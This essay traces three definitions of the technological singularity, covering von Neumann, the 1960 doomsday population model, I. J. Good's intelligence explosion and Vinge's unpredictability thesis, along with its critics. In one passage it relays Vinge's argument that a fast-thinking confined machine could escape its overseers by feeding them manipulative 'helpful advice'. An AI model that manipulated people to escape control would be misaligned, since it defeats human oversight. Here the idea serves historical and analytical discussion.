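# Three Definitions of the Singularity: Feedback Loops, Unpredictability and Extrapolated Trends

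## Early ideas: accelerating technology, growth to infinity and machines that design machines (1958–1965)

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in history that would result from advancing technology, above all artificial intelligence. The term covers three different claims. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the point after which greater-than-human minds make the future impossible for humans to foresee (the unpredictability definition). The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for a stage of technological change, which he dated by extending measured growth curves (the trend definition). The Singularity Institute, an American research organisation that began work in 2000, used it for a process in which intelligence improves the means of producing intelligence, and the improved intelligence then improves those means again (the feedback-loop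 definition).

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the other two. Computer chips could follow a measured curve for decades without anyone building a mind that people can't understand, and a machine could improve its own design a few times and then stall.

All three claims have roots in texts published between 1958 and 1965: an obituary, a paper on world population and some speculative articles about computers. None was written to define something called the Singularity, and they mix ideas that later writers separated.

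### Von Neumann's remark and the meaning of the word

John von Neumann, the mathematician who created much of game theory and planned some early work on electronic computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), his friend of 25 years, recalled in one sentence a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

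Ulam's account is the only evidence for this famous remark, and it is thin. He gives no date for the conversation. He also puts no part of the sentence in quotation marks, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The subject was therefore technology's effect on a civilisation and its interests, with no mention of thinking machines. Vinge also noticed this in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of his 1993 essay. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman intellect.

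Von Neumann expressed a similar view in an essay of his own, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He described an accelerating industrial revolution that had run out of room in the first half of the twentieth century. Since the middle of the eighteenth century, expanding technology had always found more territory to expand into, geographically and politically, and he regarded this spare room as a safety factor. He saw danger in continued acceleration on a planet of fixed size, though he did not think that progress itself had met a limit.

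In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. This is a pole, the ordinary kind of infinite point, near which a function grows large from every direction. "Essential singularity" is a technical term from the study of functions of complex numbers, and it means a point near which a function has no such regularity. The function e^(1/x) grows to infinity as x approaches zero from the positive side but shrinks to zero as x approaches from the negative side. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero within any distance of the point, however small. Ulam and von Neumann both knew the difference, and the technical sense would suit a future that nobody can predict from the approach to it, though Ulam may only have liked the sound of the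 phrase.

Physicists use "singularity" for places where their equations give infinite answers. The usual example, which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* also gives, is the centre of a black hole, where gravitational attraction approaches infinity in theoretical models that squeeze the whole mass into an infinitesimal volume. Physicists generally take such an infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies, and expect a better theory to give a finite answer. A writer who borrows the word can therefore emphasise either a quantity going to infinity or a way of understanding that stops working. Arguments from growth curves emphasise the infinity, while Vinge emphasises the failure of understanding.

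Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's immense knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". But after 1945 von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical causes, possibly because he relied too much on formal game theory.

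### A population that reaches infinity on a Friday

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

The paper starts from a mechanism. In the usual models of animal populations, crowding slows growth, because fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might differ, since people communicate and can form coalitions. A larger coalition plays a better game against nature. If so, each person's contribution to growth should rise as the population rises. Write N for the number of people and a for the growth rate per person; the assumption is then

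dN/dt = a·N, where a = a₀·N^(1/k)

with a₀ and k as constants to be found from the data. Solving this gives a curve with a date built into it:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

As the year t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. They found t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 179 billion and k = 0.99.

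Because the exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In 1960 there were about 67 years left, which gives roughly 2.7 billion people (2.8 billion with the exact exponent). The population doubles each time the remaining years halve, so each doubling is quicker than the last. This is hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a population that doubles every 35 years becomes enormous but never infinite.

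The three had assumed that growth per person would depend only weakly on population size. In a classroom exercise on the model for the Mathematical Association of America, Smith and Moore ask students to check this assumption. The feedback is in fact strong, because with k at 0.99, growth per person rises almost in direct proportion to population.

The curve fitted the data well, with a typical deviation of about 7 per cent over a hundred generations. The authors also ran a check that looks persuasive at first sight. They said that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population evidence of his own day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could predict it to within about ten. They also wrote of "the interesting singularity supposed to occur" around 2027, using the word in its mathematical sense and attaching it to a year.

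Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not believe people would breed themselves to infinity in 66 years, and used the equation to get attention. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep births equal to deaths.

In early October 2026, with the date five weeks away, there are about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives 1.7 trillion.

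| Year | Formula (billions) | Demographers' estimates, rounded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

The prediction did well for a long time, though. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby lists among the replies and sequels to the 1960 paper. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to the comparison in rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?*, the actual population dropped clearly below the curve only around 2000.

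Yet Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the mechanism's failure to a generation earlier, in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. He argues that more people had produced more technology, and more technology had supported more people. The second step failed as families in richer societies had fewer children. The population still stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century, partly because it had started above it and partly because a total changes slowly when its growth rate falls. Anyone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought the model was confirmed, about twenty years after its central assumption had stopped being true.

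This matters for every later attempt to predict a date by extending a curve. The margin of 5.5 years, for example, measures how far t₀ might shift if the equation continues to hold. It leaves out the more important risk that the equation stops holding. Von Foerster and his colleagues addressed that risk with a principle they called "adequate technology", arguing that people had always found ways to feed themselves for over 100 generations and so would for at least three more. They were right about the food, but the growth their equation described ended for a different reason.

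A close fit also doesn't rule out other curves. According to the physics site rf.mokslasplius.lt, which hosts an interactive version of the model, a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 fits reasonably well too. This small change in the exponent moves the predicted date by seventy years.

No population of physical bodies can be infinite, so the equation had to fail before November 2026 whatever the data looked like. The date is therefore only an outer limit on how long the growth law can last, and the fit can't show how much earlier it will break. Run backwards, the curve puts the first human being (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. The authors reasonably dismissed this result because an assumption about people who communicate loses its meaning in the remote past, but the same reasoning applies to the future.

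The 1960 paper combines elements of two later definitions. Its date comes from a fitted curve, as in the trend definition. Its explanation is a loop in which people make it easier to produce more people, which resembles the feedback-loop definition with population in place of intelligence.

### Good's argument: a machine that designs machines

Irving John Good added intelligence to the feedback loop. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, set out the idea at least three times in seven years. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates it to 1965, as many accounts do, but the core of the idea is older.

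Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, is mostly about nerve cells and the perceptron, an early learning machine built from artificial neurons. At the end, Good predicts that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people can have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines will then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work. He thought that whether this leads to utopia or to the extermination of the human race depends on how the machines handle it, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

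He expected the change to be sudden because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". The phrase is familiar from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium that is too small cannot sustain a chain reaction. Later writers turned the comparison into a number, the loop gain. If he was right, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, since it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

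Good's lecture also defines learning in a way that is closer to self-improvement than the famous passage is. He said that an organisation learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a second type of procedure, which experience can also improve, and so on upwards. He offered this as a guess about the layers of the cerebral cortex and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion.

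Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, people could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then see an "explosive" development, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He gave no more precise rate, but he guessed that all of this would happen in 1978.

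The same chapter raises several objections that critics later made. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case breeding human geniuses would be the best hope of an intelligence explosion, but Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as some firms and countries are too large to run. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems could be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. This last objection poses the most difficulty for the argument, because making intelligence could be one of those problems.

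The version that everybody quotes is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning. The argument takes up one paragraph near the start. Step by step it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
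2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

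People often leave out the proviso in the fifth step when they quote the paragraph. History of Information ends its quotation just before it, while flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* gives the full text, including the proviso.

The first three steps hold together well. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best machine humans can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. The exception is if humans had already reached the best possible design, which would be a strange coincidence.

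The fourth step does not follow from the definition alone. The definition compares the machine with people, but does not specify how much better the second machine is than the first, or the third than the second. Whether there is an explosion depends on these amounts. If every round brings half the improvement of the round before, the improvements add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and the total never exceeds twice the first step. Machines would still be designing better machines, as Good describes, but the improvement would level off. Good also does not say how long each round takes. He writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but gives no equation or rate of improvement to support this.

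Good never used the word "Singularity" for this, as James Barrat points out in Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*. Good's argument is the clearest ancestor of the feedback-loop definition, though elsewhere in the paper he sounds more like Vinge. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He expected the change to transform society in an unimaginable way. He also thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. Vinge quotes that sentence along with the main paragraph. Good based the forecast on his intuitions about brains, components and costs, not on a fitted curve.

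### What Good left out: the rate of growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on the missing rate. Let I stand for the level of intelligence, or of any capability that helps to produce more of itself, and let it grow according to

dI/dt = c·I^p

The left side is the speed at which I increases. The constant c scales that speed, and the exponent p determines how strongly it depends on the current level of I. When p = 0, the speed is the same at every level, so there is no feedback. When p is above zero, growth is faster at higher levels, which is positive feedback. The 1960 population model was a case of this equation, with people in place of intelligence and p close to 2.

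Start at I = 1 and set c at 0.1 a year. All the curves then set off at the same speed:

| Exponent | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (no feedback) | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 (hyperbolic) | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite | no value |

With p = 0.5 the solution is I = (1 + ct/2)², so after ten years I is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. The percentage growth rate falls despite the positive feedback, so the first doubling takes about eight years and the next nearly twelve. With p = 1 the solution is I = e^(ct), the ordinary exponential, which keeps doubling about every seven years. With p = 2 it is I = 1/(1 − ct). The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years,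 so I reaches infinity at t = 10.

Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if p is greater than 1, but any value above 1 is enough. From this starting point, it takes 1/((p − 1)·c) years, which is a century when p = 1.1. After the first ten years, the curve for p = 1.1 is at 2.87 and the exponential is at 2.72, a gap of less than 6 per cent. The population data of 1960 scattered around their curve by about 7 per cent. With that much scatter, ten years of measurements could not distinguish exponential growth from growth that ends in a singularity.

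People can be counted, but intelligence (I) has no agreed unit, so the value of p depends on the scale used. If I grows exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows linearly, with p = 0. A claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster therefore means little without saying what is being measured, such as test scores, research output or chip speed.

The exponential case, p = 1, matters most for telling the definitions apart, because exponential growth is already positive feedback. Money at compound interest earns interest on its interest, and a technology that improves by a fixed percentage each year likewise gains more in absolute terms each year than the year before. So the phrase "positive feedback", which people often use to explain what is special about an intelligence explosion, describes Kurzweil's exponential curves just as well as it describes Good's machines. The feedback-loop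 definition must also require that the thing being improved is the intelligence that does the improving. Even then, p could be 0.5, in which case Good's machines would keep designing better machines, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

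## Vinge's definition: minds beyond human understanding (1983–2010)

Vinge's definition does not depend on the exponent p. Greater-than-human minds could make the future impossible to foresee whether each generation of machines took a week or a decade to design the next. Vinge expected the change to be fast, but he came to treat its speed as a side effect.

### The 1983 column and the black hole

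In a 2001 interview, Vinge recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that things would be very different very soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, and that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because people would no longer supply the creative impetus. He developed the idea in a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

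In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He argued that novelists like himself could no longer write realistically about an interstellar future, because the world would have passed beyond human understanding long before then. He thought a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

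Vinge's 1983 column compares the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics fail. Popular accounts often say that his 1993 essay compares it to a black hole's event horizon, but the essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. An event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light can escape. The known laws of physics still work there, and an astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. Vinge's comparison to the centre therefore suggests a future that our ideas no longer fit, rather than one that is hidden from us but might be quite ordinary.

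Vinge later confirmed that he had the failure of a model in mind. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the concept. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge said he had borrowed the word from general relativity, for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is necessary. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he said this implication was probably the term's greatest weakness. He also accepted "prediction horizon" as part of his meaning, which may have helped spread the event-horizon story.

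In the 1993 essay, Vinge also wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He compared the Singularity to the shock wave in front of a fast-moving object, which moves closer as the object speeds up.

### Cause and effect in the 1993 essay

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In the abstract he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". Many readers know the essay as the source of the unpredictability definition, but unpredictability comes at the end of its argument:

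1. Technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence.
2. These entities drive progress, which becomes much more rapid.
3. Progress then includes the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale".
4. The change throws away all the previous rules, and people have to discard their old models of the world.

In Vinge's definition, superhuman minds cause human models to fail. His reason is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests an animal's design in the world itself, by whether the animal lives or dies. People can simulate "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations on faster hardware would have a similar advantage over people.

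In the third step, Vinge repeated Good's argument and added the timing it lacked, saying that each round of improvement would take less time than the last. He called the result an "exponential runaway", though equal percentage improvements in ever shorter rounds would produce growth faster than exponential.

The essay also contains two accounts of what makes the event a Singularity. When discussing von Neumann, Vinge writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later he imagines a future in which no machine ever wakes up, and writes that there would then never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The two go together if superhuman minds always cause a runaway, as he expected. But if engineers built one superhuman mind, and neither they nor the machine could find a way to build a better one, there would be superhumanity without a runaway.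 The essay doesn't make clear whether this would count as a Singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a similar ambiguity in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He separated three claims, which he called Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and the future remained predictable, it was unclear whether there would have been no Singularity or whether Vinge would have been wrong about its nature.

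Vinge answered part of this by calling Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence and reducing his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. On this version, the solitary superhuman mind counts as a Singularity if people find its work harder to understand than earlier progress.

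### The window from 2005 to 2030

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. To avoid giving a date that kept moving, Vinge wrote in the 1993 essay that he would be surprised if the event happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

Vinge based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw processing power. Vinge's window lies just inside the resulting range of 2002 to 2032. Some people thought that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 50 years at one doubling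 every 18 months. Vinge thought that in this case hardware progress would level off before the gap closed, because people could not automate the design work, and there might never be a Singularity.

Vinge therefore dated the singularity by extrapolating a trend, as the trend definition does, but his curve covers only hardware. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", with self-aware machines arriving only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The 2030 date is his personal judgement, since he did not estimate how long this delay would last.

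He later became more cautious about the method but kept the dates. Vinge (2005) advised the USENIX computing conference, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that his friends were asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He said he still thought it was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, and he still expected it within the same window, which ends about four years from now.

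In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) also described how the forecast could fail. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody learns to write the necessary software. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, customers stop demanding faster chips that nobody can use properly, and hardware improvement slows down although physics would allow more. By 2040, the Singularity has not arrived, and elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where it is.

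Vinge called his formula for this future "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. According to the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear growth in results. Vinge offered this as a possibility to watch for, without claiming it was true.

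In the 1998 replies, Vinge also named signs of the opposite outcome. If engineers of very large systems gave up fully deterministic design and turned to biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Persistent technological unemployment would be another sign. These expectations are fairly specific for an author remembered for calling the future unknowable, but they all concern the years before the Singularity. Vinge made this distinction in 2010, saying that people knew no more than before about the world after the Singularity, while the run-up "should be a more tractable question".

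### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Good had written about a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

- Engineers could develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
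- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because he saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one has to succeed. But the routes are not independent, since he said the first three depend largely on better hardware. If hardware stopped improving, it would hold back three of the four.

Vinge called human-computer teamwork "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and research on direct links to the brain. He thought a link of only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, while a connection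 to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer path, but he was not convinced by his own proposals. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Amplification also complicates his definition. He granted in 2010 that people who are becoming smarter might find the Singularity as "transparent and navigable" as earlier revolutions.

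Vinge revised the list over the years. In a September talk, Vinge (2005) put biological research under intelligence amplification and added fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small networked processors in everyday objects. By 2010 he called this route "Digital Gaia" and considered it clear-cut and credible. He was less hopeful about biology, writing that "biological life doesn't have legs" in this context.

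In 1998, during a two-week debate on a mailing list, Vinge had already ranked a very sudden transition through distributed systems as the most likely outcome, though he called such betting "really foolish". His second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. His message appears in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

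### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity, which matters more for unpredictability than the choice of route. He called a mind that thinks like a human but faster "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed" of a human-equivalent mind. The quality of thought would also differ, though he found it hard to say precisely how.

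Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine even a weakly superhuman machine, one that only thinks faster than a human. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner could spend years composing each piece of "helpful advice", and Vinge had little doubt that some of it would eventually lead to the prisoner's release.

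Vinge illustrated the idea of strong superhumanity by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. If he was right, speed alone cannot turn a mind into a higher kind of mind.

Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, used the same example against Vinge. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* he accepted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI. But he argued that fast human-level minds would still have limited imaginations and have to wait for the results of experiments. He pointed out that human researchers have not yet made themselves smarter, and he saw no reason why machines with human-level intelligence should quickly do better. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

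Vinge conceded part of this in the mailing-list debate. He wrote that an uploaded human, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer, would be only weakly superhuman if it just ran faster. Such minds "would not become much greater within themselves", but to the outside world they would still be superhuman in a sense.

For strong superhumanity, Vinge imagined minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and that can copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought the classical frame of good and evil would not fit them, because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds. This is a more specific reason for unpredictability than high intelligence. When people predict behaviour, they assume separate individuals with fairly stable interests, and these minds might not be separate individuals.

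### The argument from chess

Vinge argued for unpredictability mostly by comparing people with animals. There is also a direct argument, which chess illustrates. If a weak player could always predict a much stronger player's move, the weak player could play that move in every position and would be just as strong. Since the weak player is not as strong, the predictions must sometimes fail. In the same way, nobody can always foresee the choices of a mind that makes better choices than they do.

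The reasoning is valid but proves less than Vinge needed, because it shows that some of the moves will be surprising without showing that the result will be. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points, and someone rated 800 points above should score about 99 per cent. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast from the ratings alone. The result therefore becomes easier to predict as the stronger player improves, even though that player's moves become harder to predict.

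A spectator can predict that the stronger player will win because the spectator knows what the player wants and the rules define a win. Outside a game, a forecaster may not know what a mind wants or what would count as success. If a superhuman mind is trying to cure a disease, people can expect the patients to recover without knowing what the treatment will be. If nobody knows what the mind is trying to do, being confident that it will succeed doesn't help anyone predict a particular outcome.

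The argument is also weaker for minds that are faster than human minds but no smarter. A person with enough time could work out any move that a sped-up human mind would make. Such a mind would still be unpredictable in practice, because it could act before anyone finished working out its move, but it would not be beyond human understanding.

### Bostrom and Nielsen on prediction

The chess argument depends on knowing a superintelligence's goal, and Bostrom suggested a way to predict it in his reply to Vinge. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what these minds value. With advanced technology, superintelligences will have great power to make the world match their values. One could therefore start predicting the long-run future by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence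 appears. Each value is best satisfied by a particular state of the world, and history would run along a "track" towards one of these states.

The weak point is the assumption that the creators succeed in passing on their values. Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values, but thought this would take "a serious mistake". The prediction depends heavily on how likely such a mistake is. He also admitted that someone who knew the winning value might still be unable to calculate what the world would look like or imagine what living in it would feel like.

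Some of his other predictions depend less on knowing a superintelligence's goals. He expected it to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought that competing superintelligences would behave in some ways as economic theory predicts. The first prediction is plausible for a wide range of goals, because matter and energy are useful for most purposes.

Bostrom also had a practical objection. Unpredictability implies that people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, so they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of trying. Vinge did not accept this consequence, and he assumed that people can foresee something about the aftermath. In the 1993 essay he wrote that people have the freedom to establish initial conditions and to make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others", and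 in his 2005 talks he explained why a transition lasting years would be safer than one lasting hours.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means, arguing in the same collection that to predict something is to assign different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, observers could not be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but they could reasonably give him a very high probability. If the future were completely unpredictable, every possibility would deserve the same probability, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim this about a world with superhuman machines.

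Nielsen said that physics at least rules some futures out. Machines very probably can't send signals faster than light, however intelligent they are. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen admitted that these limits are arguably not the interesting part, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions.

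### Can people understand a greater mind?

Vinge's comparisons with animals suggest that people would lack the concepts to understand superhuman minds, as well as being unable to predict them, just as a goldfish has no concept of most of the things people do. In the 1998 collection, Hanson replied that understanding does not depend on a creature's place in a single ranking of intelligence. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, but people have language and general reasoning, and can learn about minds quite unlike their own. He expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp boundary.

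Damien Sullivan took this further with a result from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps. In the mailing-list message *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) concluded that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He found it slightly incoherent to believe that a computer can think, which implies that thinking is computation, and also that some computed thoughts are intrinsically beyond people.

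Sullivan's argument is a good answer to the claim that superhuman thought is incomprehensible in principle, but it helps little in practice. By 2010, as Vinge noted, the fastest computers had reached petaflops speeds, about 10^15 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of such a machine's work. Sullivan allowed that people might run out of memory, and that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time they reached it. Someone who carries out every step correctly may also fail to see what the whole calculation is about, just as a clerk can add up columns of figures without knowing what the company sells.

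Finney and colleagues record Hal Finney's argument, made in the mailing-list debate, that insects predict people reasonably well at the level of detail that matters to the insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, while lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. People might likewise predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the rest. But a butterfly's instinct doesn't warn it that someone is about to plough up its meadow, and what people most want to know about superhuman minds is closer to that kind of event than to the simple behaviour butterflies can predict.

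Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, with vast processing beneath it, so the superhuman would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge still found the "mild form" of his claim, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than the past, very credible. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but after a further exchange he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

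### The stock market objection

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that unpredictability is nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which people can't predict, he argued, the stock market is already "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He added that futurists are notoriously bad at predicting. Few people in the 1440s would have imagined mass literacy, but Szabo saw no reason to call it or other unforeseen social changes singularities.

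One answer is that markets and weather are predictable in important ways. Nobody knows tomorrow's share prices, but investors have a fair idea of how much prices usually move in a year, and meteorologists can say that July will be warmer than January. But this is a doubtful defence of Vinge's definition, because the future after the Singularity may also be predictable in outline, as Bostrom and Nielsen argued.

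Sullivan's message contains a better answer, although he was criticising Vinge. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, he wrote, but Vinge feared that people would be "unable to imagine possibilities at all". When a share price falls unexpectedly, analysts can explain the fall the next day in terms that investors already know. Szabo's example of literacy is harder to dismiss, because literacy changed what people could think about. Even so, people who lived through that change could learn to read. If Vinge was right about strong superhumanity, unenhanced people could not catch up by learning.

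Vinge's defenders can also point to his later wording, which compares the Singularity with earlier changes. His descriptions of what lies beyond it varied considerably:

| Year | Occasion | Vinge's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Omni* column | the world will pass "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1993 | NASA symposium | "a point where our old models must be discarded" |
| 1998 | Replies to critics | progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances |
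| April 2005 | USENIX talk | "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances" |
| 2007 | Long Now Foundation talk | "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" |
| 2010 | AI conference talk | the intelligence of the top players "would be beyond us" |

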